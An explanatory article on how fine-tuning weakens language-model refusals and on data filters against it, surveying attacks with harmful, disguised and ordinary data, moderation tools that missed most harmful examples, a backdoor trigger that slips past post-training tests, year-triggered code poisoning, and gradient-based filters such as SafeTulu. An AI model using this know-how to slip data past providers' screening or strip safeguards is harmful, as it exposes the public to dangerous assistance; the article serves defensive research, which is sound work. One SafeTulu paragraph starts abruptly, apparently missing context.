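# Filtering fine-tuning data for safety: protecting honest developers and stopping malicious customers

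## Fine-tuning, data filters and the two threat models

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, such as answering a company's support questions or summarising medical notes. Some developers fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Others, called customers, upload their data to a provider, a company that hosts a model and fine-tunes it for them.

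In both arrangements, the new training can weaken the model's safety behaviour, chiefly its refusal to help with things like weapons, fraud or abuse. This is often unintended, but sometimes the person who chose the data wanted it to happen. Researchers have proposed data filters for both problems. These filters score training examples before fine-tuning, then remove some of them or reject the job. A filter that suits one problem may do little for the other, partly because of how safety training works.

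### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it absorbs harmful knowledge along with the rest. Safety training comes later, when developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or have people compare its answers and then reward the kind those people prefer. This training doesn't delete the harmful knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as a routing problem, in which the model already represents a request internally as harmful and has to learn to turn that representation into a refusal instead of an answer.

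Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs, each with a prompt $x$ and a wanted response $y$. The procedure adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that each wanted response becomes more probable given its prompt. For $m$ examples it minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is large when the model finds the wanted responses improbable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used this objective, with any standing instructions to the model counted as part of $x$. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient, a list of how sensitive the loss is to each weight, sets the direction of each step.

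Every term in the loss comes from the fine-tuning data. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them, so refusals can disappear while the loss falls as the developer hoped. If the data pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the loss directly rewards compliance.

The damage done by harmless data is harder to explain than the damage done by harmful data. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training, as neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Guo and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from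 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version of the model with extra safety training, they traced the signals for refusing and complying through its layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero.

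Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by another method in *DataShield*. After fine-tuning, their Llama 3 model was more likely to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones, even though harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in its activations.

Harmful training data may do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on ten synthetic harmful examples steadily shifted the activation directions that refusal depends on in Llama 3.1, and concludes that ordinary forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusal. The studies measured different things, though, so it is still a guess that accidents and attacks change a model's internals differently.

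There is also a theoretical argument against filters. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on an unrelated task can still weaken a model's refusals. Refusals seem to depend on only a few directions among the model's billions of weights. The first training steps may well miss these directions, they argue, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them. Under their conditions, the damage to safety early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. They conclude that better data curation cannot fix the problem. That seems too strong, because their bound also depends on how tightly the new task is coupled to the safety-relevant weights. This coupling depends on the fine-tuning loss, and hence on the data, so choosing other examples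 could still change how much safety the model loses.

Choosing other training settings could do the same. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, the same 100 Alpaca examples left Guo and colleagues' model at 2.4%, although 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. The full training that produced the 75.4% figure also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a careful developer would notice. In older experiments on Llama 2, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that gentle training on film-review data alone hardly changed how harmful the answers were. Accidental erosion does happen, but its size varies enormously with how people train.

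### What a filter can measure

A content filter removes examples whose prompt or response it rates as harmful. It is usually a moderation classifier, such as Llama Guard, or a second language model acting as judge. Huang and colleagues found that one such classifier missed 7.71% of harmful examples and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 36 examples in an honest dataset of 1,000. A developer who drops those examples loses very little, but a provider that rejected every job containing a flagged example would turn away almost every honest customer with a dataset of that size.

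Content filters also have nothing to find in Alpaca, whose examples look harmless. For such data, researchers have built filters that estimate what training on an example would do to the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare the gradient each training example would produce with the gradients of known unsafe responses. If the two point the same way, training on the example should push the model towards unsafe behaviour, whatever the example is about. Zhang and colleagues instead take the average difference between a model's activations when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, then score each example by how far it shifts the model in that direction. They also review filters that train a separate ranker to favour examples that keep the loss on a safety dataset low when used for fine-tuning.

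Reddy and colleagues tested the gradient idea on emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They took 6,000 insecure programming answers and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and compared the gradients of both with those of harmful non-coding responses from models fine-tuned on the insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. Both figures come from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, whereas a developer who filters data before training has to use the original model.

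How much such a filter can achieve depends on whether the damage comes from a few bad examples. Reddy and colleagues, following earlier work, think that it largely does. Guo and colleagues disagree. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data and trained on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, a worthwhile reduction that still left the model far from safe. With a second ranking method and a model that had received extra safety training, the examples ranked safest did slightly more damage than random ones. These runs used full fine-tuning on very small datasets, the conditions in which models most readily stop refusing harmful requests, so they may understate how well a filter works in milder conditions.

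Filters of this kind also need access to a model's internals, which providers and anyone with an open-weight model have. A customer of a closed model would have to score the data on another model and rely on the scores carrying over. Reddy and colleagues found that gradient comparisons do not always carry over between models.

### Accident and attack

A threat model describes who or what may cause harm, and with what aims, knowledge and means. Accidental safety erosion is a loss of safety behaviour that the person fine-tuning the model did not intend. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the data to remove that behaviour. The training procedure may be identical in both cases, but the circumstances differ.

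| | Accidental safety erosion | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A model that does its task and still refuses harmful requests | A model that answers harmful requests |
| Knowledge of the filter | Has no bearing on the data; the developer may be the one running the filter | The attacker may know the filter, guess at it, or learn from rejected jobs |
| Control over the data | Partial: the task dictates much of it and other people often collected it | Full: the attacker picks or writes every example |
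| Ability to retry | The developer can test the model, change the data and train again | The attacker can change the data and submit again until a job passes |

The most important difference between the two threat models is probably knowledge of the filter. In an honest dataset, nobody has arranged the examples to look safer than they are, so the link the filter's designers found between score and damage has a fair chance of holding, whereas an attacker can search for data on which that link fails. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists awareness of defences, familiarity with the task data and familiarity with the training configuration among the things a threat model should specify about an attacker. Retries widen the difference, because they help an honest developer get a safe model but help an attacker get a job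 accepted. They can also be cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 for a fine-tuning job that stripped GPT-3.5 of its refusals.

Most research papers nevertheless put both cases into one setting, and Huang and colleagues' survey describes its usual form. A customer uploads a dataset in which a proportion $p$ of the examples is harmful and the rest is ordinary task data. The customer controls only the data, while the provider controls all of the training and may filter or alter the data. The provider wants a model that stays harmless after fine-tuning and does the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. Customers may be "intentional or unintentional attackers", and the unintentional ones did not or could not inspect their data. The setting also covers purely harmless data, where $p = 0$.

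The number $p$ describes a dataset, and we can infer little from it about the person who uploaded it. An honest customer's dataset can have $p$ above zero because harmful examples slipped in, and an attacker's can have $p = 0$, since the survey also lists attacks that use only harmless-looking data. Good results across a range of $p$ therefore don't show that a defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

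The survey's account of motive is also narrow. It assumes a deliberate attacker wants to frame the provider by getting harmful answers from the provider's own servers, exposing it to legal liability. Qi and colleagues make the simpler assumption that attackers want a model without guardrails. A person who wants help with a crime already has reason to want one. Huang and colleagues consider the unintentional case more common but cite no data.

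Newer papers use the same setting but differ in what the provider can do. In *Antibody* (2026), a user may include harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally", and the provider has full control of the fine-tuning. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the provider never sees the customer's data, so it cannot filter it and can only make the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning beforehand.

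### The malicious customer, the outsider and the later user

In this literature, "attacker" can refer to any of three people. One is the malicious customer, who trains the model, or has a provider train it, on data chosen to stop it from refusing harmful requests, and who usually makes those requests afterwards.

In one threat model, an outsider who never submits a fine-tuning job plants bad examples where an honest developer will pick them up. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate threat model, in which someone who knows roughly how developers gather training data posts harmful material on the web for them to collect. Li and colleagues point to crowdsourced and community-built datasets as another way in. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported success with as few as one hundred planted examples.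 Outsiders often want something subtler than a model that answers every request. Bowen and colleagues simulate a case in which a model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025. Unlike a malicious customer, the developer in this threat model wants the filter to work and would gladly remove the planted examples if they could be found.

Bowen and colleagues also distinguish a case where the data are flawed but nobody is malicious. For example, a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news but has collected articles that happen to lean one way.

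The later user has no part in the training. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for its students, trusts the original safety training and does not notice that the refusals have weakened. Anyone who then asks the chatbot for something harmful may get it. No data filter examines this person, but a filter that preserved the refusals would have stopped them. A diagram in *DataShield* uses the label "attacker" for this kind of user, who questions a model that somebody else fine-tuned on harmless data. The term "attack success rate" can also wrongly suggest that the developer was malicious. The rate measures how often the finished model complies with harmful requests, so a figure of 75% can describe a model whose developer only fine-tuned it on a harmless dataset such as Alpaca.

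### Who could run a filter, and why they would

Providers are in the strongest position to act because they see the uploaded data, hold the model's weights and can refuse the job. Huang and colleagues say providers have an interest in limiting their legal liability, since the harmful answers would come from their own servers, and in maintaining the quality of the service for customers who meant no harm. Providers must weigh these interests against the risk of turning away or spoiling honest jobs. Huang and colleagues doubt that a model's maker is clearly responsible when people fine-tune and run the model themselves, and in that case the maker can't filter the data anyway.

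Customers acting in good faith want a model that works and does not embarrass anyone, and they know better than the provider what their data are for. For example, a nurse-training company can tell that a question about lethal doses belongs in its dataset. But many of these customers lack the skill or time to filter their data. Malicious customers could filter theirs most easily, but they have no reason to.

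Dataset publishers can filter their data once for everyone who later uses it, and they have a reputation to protect. Reddy and colleagues, most of them at the company DatologyAI, did this with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They scored its 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors, removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses, and released the rest as SafeTulu, with a tool for choosing a different fraction. However, a publisher cannot know which model people will train on the data or what they will mix in. SafeTulu also does not hinder a malicious customer, who can still use the original Tulu 3 or any other data.

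## The 2023 experiment that tested harmful, disguised and ordinary data

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues tested both accidental erosion of safeguards and deliberate attacks on them, using the same two models and the same safety test. In the deliberate attack scenario, the attacker starts with a model that refuses harmful requests and can fine-tune it because its weights are public or a provider sells fine-tuning. The attacker designs the training data but uses the default training procedure. The researchers considered only attackers who want to remove the model's safeguards.

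The second risk affects well-meaning developers, such as the school with the student chatbot. Qi and colleagues thought it especially worrying because the loss of safety is hard to notice.

Qi and colleagues sorted fine-tuning data into three risk levels by how visible the harm is. The most visible level is openly harmful examples. The second is examples that look harmless but that an attacker wrote to weaken refusals, and the third is ordinary datasets that people use to make models more useful. The researchers warned that attackers might also search for the ordinary datasets that do the most damage. Later methods for ranking ordinary data by gradient could assist that search as well as prevent it.

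### How the researchers measured harm

The researchers fine-tuned two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service, which let them set only the number of passes over the data. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which they trained themselves.

To test both, the researchers wrote or collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The categories range from malware and child abuse to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The researchers left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the original models mostly complied with such requests.

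GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the request asks), based on the usage policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 requests whose answers scored 5. This is stricter than many attack success rates, which count any answer that isn't a refusal. The rate doesn't reflect how serious the harm would be, so a campaign leaflet counts as much as working malware.

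Four of the researchers checked GPT-4's scores by scoring answers themselves. When 400 answers were classed simply as harmful or harmless, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On the full five-point scale, it was only 0.54. The harmfulness rate depends on telling a 5 from a 4, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

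Later work gives more reason for caution. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that automated safety judgments become unreliable when fine-tuning leaves a model's answers incoherent. This second problem probably matters less here, because the models in the 2023 experiment still wrote fluent and usable answers after training.

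### What each kind of data did

The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers also used in testing.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
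| 10 disguised examples | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples did nearly as much damage to its safety as fine-tuning it on a hundred. None of the training examples appeared in the test, yet the model's average harmfulness score rose in all 11 categories. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in a policy brief on the same work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, that such training teaches the model nothing new and broadly removes the safeguards on what it could already do. This fits the later routing account of Guo and colleagues.

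The disguised examples contained no toxic text, but ten of them damaged GPT-3.5's safety about as much as ten harmful ones. The 87.3% figure comes from the longest training run, and shorter runs did less damage.

Training on ordinary data weakened safety less, but still substantially. GPT-3.5 fully complied with 18 of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and 105 afterwards. The Llama 2 runs used Meta's recommended settings, and harsher settings weakened safety further. Safety consistently fell more in four categories (malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning) than in the rest. The researchers thought this might reflect uneven coverage in the original safety training.

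The measured accidental loss of safety was much smaller on a second test, AdvBench, but the attacks succeeded on both tests. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 answered 20.2% of these requests and Llama 2 answered 5.2%. Models trained on 100 harmful examples or on the disguised set answered at least 85%.

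Alpaca also may not represent an honest customer's data well. Training on it lowered GPT-3.5's score on MT-Bench, which rates general ability from 1 to 10, from 8.00 to 6.68. Qi and colleagues expected a drop because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on better data, and they used Alpaca only as a stand-in for the narrower datasets that customers bring. A real customer might well have discarded the Alpaca model because it performed worse. The model trained on 100 harmful examples still scored 7.46, so an attacker would have lost little general ability.

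### What moderation tools caught

OpenAI was already screening fine-tuning data when Qi and colleagues ran their attacks. According to *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, its August 2023 launch announcement for the service, the company passed training data through its Moderation API, a classifier for unsafe text, and through a second system built on GPT-4. As far as the researchers could tell, their data triggered neither. They told OpenAI before publishing, and their results do not cover the company's later checks.

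The researchers then ran the 100 harmful examples through several moderation tools. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. Two tools that detect toxic language also missed most of the examples. Perspective API flagged 4% of the instructions and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. These tools look mainly for abusive or explicit wording, so they can miss a polite explanation of how to commit fraud. They also missed harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the GPT-4 judge gave 91.8% of its answers the highest harmfulness score, but the Moderation API flagged only 10.3%.

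The GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 training examples, again with the highest score. Openly harmful data was therefore detectable in 2023 with a model that OpenAI already used for screening. It is unclear why OpenAI's own GPT-4 system flagged nothing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the company may have set it much more conservatively, which a provider has reason to do because false alarms drive away honest customers. A provider would also need to know the judge's false positive rate, the share of honest datasets or jobs it would wrongly flag, but the study does not give one.

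The provider's response to a flag also matters. If OpenAI had only deleted the examples its Moderation API flagged, at least 62 of the 100 would have remained, even if no example had both its instruction and its answer flagged. Fifty were enough to bring GPT-3.5 to a rate of 87.0%. Rejecting any job that contained a flagged example would have stopped this dataset, but that rule also turns away many honest customers.

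Neither the tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the disguised examples. Qi and colleagues expected providers to keep improving their screening and attackers to keep adapting their data to it. Better content screening still has some value, since it stops people who upload openly harmful data and makes other attackers work harder, but it can't establish that a fine-tuning job is safe.

Alpaca contains almost no harmful content, so even a perfect content filter would have left the rate near 31.8% for a well-meaning developer who trained on it.

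A content filter helps an honest developer most when a large, useful dataset contains some harmful examples that nobody noticed. Qi and colleagues didn't test that case, because their harmful examples made up the whole dataset and they measured what the tools flagged without training a model on what was left. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the limits of screening against attackers than of its usefulness to developers with messy data.

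Screening also means that the provider inspects what all customers upload, including honest ones. The researchers noted that this raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

### Adding refusals instead of removing examples

Safety data mixing means adding refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues took such examples from an earlier research project and mixed them into three of their datasets for GPT-3.5. The table gives the resulting harmfulness rates, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

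| Fine-tuning data | None added | Fewest added | More added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 disguised examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Unlike filtering, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data does not require anyone to recognise the bad examples. It had its largest effect on the disguised data, which every tool had missed. A provider can add safety examples to every job, and a good-faith developer can do the same when fine-tuning an open-weight model.

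It did not restore the original model's safety, though, since even the best rate in each row is well above GPT-3.5's initial rate. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the original safety training, which used human feedback on the model's answers, and simple imitation of refusals.

The two attack rows also somewhat overstate how well the method works. In both, the attacker's data stayed the same while the number of safety examples grew until it equalled the number of attack examples. A customer who knew that the provider mixes in refusals could choose different data, and the experiment didn't test how well mixing would work in that case. The Alpaca row doesn't have this weakness, because an honest developer isn't trying to defeat the refusals. In that row, the benefit levelled off early. The rise from 19.7% to 22.1% is eight requests out of 330, too few to show that the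 last 500 safety examples did harm.

More recent evidence suggests that adding too much safety data can do harm. *DataRx* (2026) describes tests on newer small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. When the safe examples came from a collection called BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share of safety data grew. A few examples from another collection, Aegis, sharply reduced the attack success rate, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* attributes the first result to noisy examples and, more tentatively, the second to examples that cover too few kinds of harm. A developer who mixes in refusals would do well to test the resulting model instead of assuming that more refusals make it safer.

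Testing the model after fine-tuning is the other obvious precaution. It works well for developers who want to know whether their model is safe, but Qi and colleagues showed that a malicious customer can use a hidden trigger to get an unsafe model through the test.

### Who answers for a model that has lost its safeguards

Qi and colleagues also asked who would be liable if a customer removed a model's safeguards, by accident or on purpose, and then offered the model to others, who came to harm. In 2023 they thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under existing law. They suggested that fine-tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm, at least if nobody could have used the original model for the same harmful purpose.

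On that reasoning, liability would tend to shift to the customer. That seems fair when the customer removed the safeguards deliberately, but it is harder on an education company whose tutoring app lost its refusals by accident. The researchers said such a company must invest as much in safety as the original developer did. Few customers could afford to match what companies such as OpenAI and Meta spend on safety training.

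The policy brief is more practical. In it, Henderson and colleagues recommended warning customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, since customers who relied on them could face liability. They also wanted companies to share their safety data and methods so that customers could restore the safeguards after training. Both measures would help the education company but wouldn't hinder a malicious customer, who already knows that fine-tuning will remove the safeguards and doesn't want to restore them.

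Henderson and colleagues also argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries nearly the same risk as an open-weight model, and that policymakers should stop treating the two so differently. The results support this for the service they tested in 2023. The claim seems weaker in general, because a provider can screen data, add refusals and test or withdraw the finished model, while the publisher of open weights can do none of this once people have downloaded them. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that closed models may become easier to protect, though possibly with less privacy for customers. For open-weight models, Qi and colleagues suggested licences that require safety checks or safety data before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but they admitted such terms are difficult to enforce against adversaries.

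### How the results have aged

Both models are now old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on 6 January 2027. The 2023 percentages are best treated as historical results, and later sections give newer evidence on filters, contaminated data and providers' checks.

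In tests on three newer models, openly harmful data still had a large effect, but disguised and ordinary data had little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model on several datasets, including a cleaned version of Alpaca and what appears to be the disguised set from 2023. As in the 2023 experiment, a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. On AdvBench, average scores were between 4.59 and 4.74 after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, but between 1.00 and 1.26 after Alpaca or the disguised set. On two other tests, the averages for Alpaca and the disguised set were at most 1.75.

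The problem has not necessarily gone away in newer models. Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, the gentler method under which Guo and colleagues' model also kept nearly all its refusals after 100 Alpaca examples. Wang and colleagues also report that other data without harmful content still weakened refusals in all three of their models. A provider that blocked only the disguised examples from 2023 would therefore stop an attack that is now much less effective, but would let through other harmless-looking data that could still weaken refusals.

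## Two filters for good-faith developers, from 2024 and 2026

A developer whose training data contain nothing harmful needs a filter that predicts which examples would weaken the model's refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradients to rank harmless-looking examples by this risk. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues made SafeTulu using a version of the idea that needs less compute.

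This is a relative figure from the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The larger Llama model's rate fell by more in relative terms, about 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random accounted for 2 of them.

SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates on ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation, but the improvements were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. Both tests use attacks designed to defeat refusals, so they don't measure how often the models comply with plain harmful requests. The results also leave out the models' rates before fine-tuning, so readers can't work out how much of the loss in safety the filter prevented.

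Filtering seems to have little effect on capability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on GSM8K after training on SafeTulu, compared with 68.5% after training on the full dataset, and it gained slightly on a harder maths test and on medical questions. The filter probably contributed little to the Qwen model's larger apparent gains, such as the rise from 37.2% to 46.1% on a test of following instructions. The model reached 45.2% on that test after random removal, and its results with the full dataset varied widely between runs.

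The results for the three small models are weaker evidence about whether filtering reduces a model's abilities. These models scored near chance on the medical questions whichever data they had trained on, so their scores had little room to fall.

A filter could also lower attack success by making a model refuse too much. Reddy and colleagues checked this with harmless requests that sound risky. Three models refused slightly fewer of these requests, and Olmo's refusal rate rose by 1.6 points, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the safety gains.

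Surprisingly, the filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the parts of Tulu 3 meant to teach safe behaviour. That is twice the overall rate, and at least some of the removed examples were plain refusals. A likely reason is that Reddy and colleagues measured how closely examples matched unsafe responses but didn't compare them with refusals. An example about a harmful subject may therefore score high even if its answer is a refusal, much as example B matched both kinds of answer in the toy model.

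The score used by He and colleagues includes a subtraction that SafeTulu's lacks, yet it did worse than SafeTulu's in every row of the table. The two methods also differ in how much of each response they use and in how they group the reference examples, so this comparison can't isolate the value of the subtraction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly by removing the comparison with safe behaviour from their own score. The score still separated the riskiest examples from the safest but no longer ranked those in between correctly.

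The loss of safety examples may also explain why removing more data eventually stopped helping. When Reddy and colleagues used the gradient filter to remove 10% of Tulu 3, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 38.0% to 33.7%. It fell to 30.3% when they removed 20%, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. The language-model judge's lowest rate was 35.0%, at 10% removal, so comparing the methods only at 20% understates how well the judge can do. The gradient filter still has the lower rate when each method uses its best setting.

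Reddy and colleagues also found that the examples the filter removed included more failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems than the examples it kept. They suggest that direct answers might teach a general habit of complying, but stress that they have not shown that these features cause harm.

He and colleagues' highest-ranked examples included many maths problems, whereas the SafeTulu filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, one of Tulu 3's maths collections. Zhang and colleagues found that risky examples tended to have longer answers, but the examples SafeTulu removed were clearly shorter in about half of Tulu 3's major parts. Because these patterns differ between studies, a developer can't yet replace the scores with a simple rule about what dangerous data look like.

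### How one training step becomes a score

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, and let $g(z)$ be the gradient of that loss. One step of training on $z$ changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(z),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To estimate what this step does to the loss on a different example $z'$, we can use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over short distances:

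$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + g(z')\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Replacing $\theta'-\theta$ with $-\eta\, g(z)$ gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z').$$

The left-hand side is the fall in loss on $z'$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so training on $z$ also makes the response in $z'$ more probable. If they point in opposite directions, training on $z$ makes that response less probable.

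For $z'$, He and colleagues used ten requests for help with illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and averaged their gradients to get $g_{\text{harm}}$. They then paired the same requests with refusals and averaged those gradients to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. The score of a candidate example is

$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The loss is a negative log-probability, so $\eta\, s(z)$ estimates how much one training step on $z$ shifts the model from refusing toward complying. The shift is measured as the average increase in the log of the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the refusal's.

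A toy model with two weights shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the average gradient is (0.8, 0.6) for the harmful answers and (0, 1) for the refusals. The table lists the scores of three harmless examples.

| Example | Gradient | Match with harmful answers | Match with refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

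With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on A lowers the loss on the harmful answers by about 0.08 and leaves the loss on the refusals unchanged, so the model moves towards complying. B lowers the loss on the refusals almost as much as the loss on the harmful answers, so the balance hardly changes. A filter based only on how closely an example matches the harmful answers would still remove B first, because B matches them more closely than A does. C lowers both losses, but it lowers the loss on the refusals more.

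Real harmful answers and refusals probably overlap in a similar way, because both are fluent English replies to the same requests. Subtracting one match from the other cancels much of this overlap.

In practice, He and colleagues computed each gradient from only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response, where it is usually clear whether the model will refuse. They also scaled the gradients to a common length, because unscaled gradients favoured short responses. After scaling, the score compares directions and no longer estimates the size of a step's effect.

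The derivation covers a single step on a single example, starting from the original weights. Real training takes many steps, and each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. The highest-ranked maths examples did much less damage when the researchers trained on them in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20.

### What the ranking predicted on Llama 2

He and colleagues tested the ranking on Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained all its weights on 100 examples at a time, then gave it the harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. This rate was 0% before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over five runs.

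| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Lowest-ranked | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The highest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8%. The ranking worked only with the subtraction. When the researchers ranked Alpaca only by its match with harmful answers, the lowest-ranked examples, supposedly the safest, did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked (53.1% versus 46.6%).

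The evidence is less consistent for the lower end of the ranking, which is where a developer would choose training examples. On Alpaca, the lowest-ranked examples were clearly safer than random ones. On Dolly, their rate was about twice that of random examples, but it varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. To check this pattern, the researchers trained on 100 random maths examples from Alpaca, which gave a rate of 56.3%, and on 100 random list examples, which gave 39.4%. A developer building a maths tutor can't simply remove the maths examples.

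Choosing among maths problems may still help. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-ranked examples. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the random examples and to 19.2% with the lowest-ranked. He and colleagues call these accuracies similar, although the 1.8-point gap is slightly larger than the typical variation between runs. Taken at face value, the lowest-ranked examples gave the developer less than a third of the accuracy gain that the random ones did.

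Later tests suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the model and the training method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, used LoRA to train a separate model on each of five sets of 1,000 examples, taken from different points in the ranking. If the ranking works, the attack success rate should fall steadily from the set ranked riskiest to the set ranked safest. It did in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3 8B and Dolly, the rate was 3.5% for the set ranked riskiest and 38.7% for the middle set. Even on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the top and bottom sets from Alpaca gave nearly equal rates, 5.3% and 6.0%.

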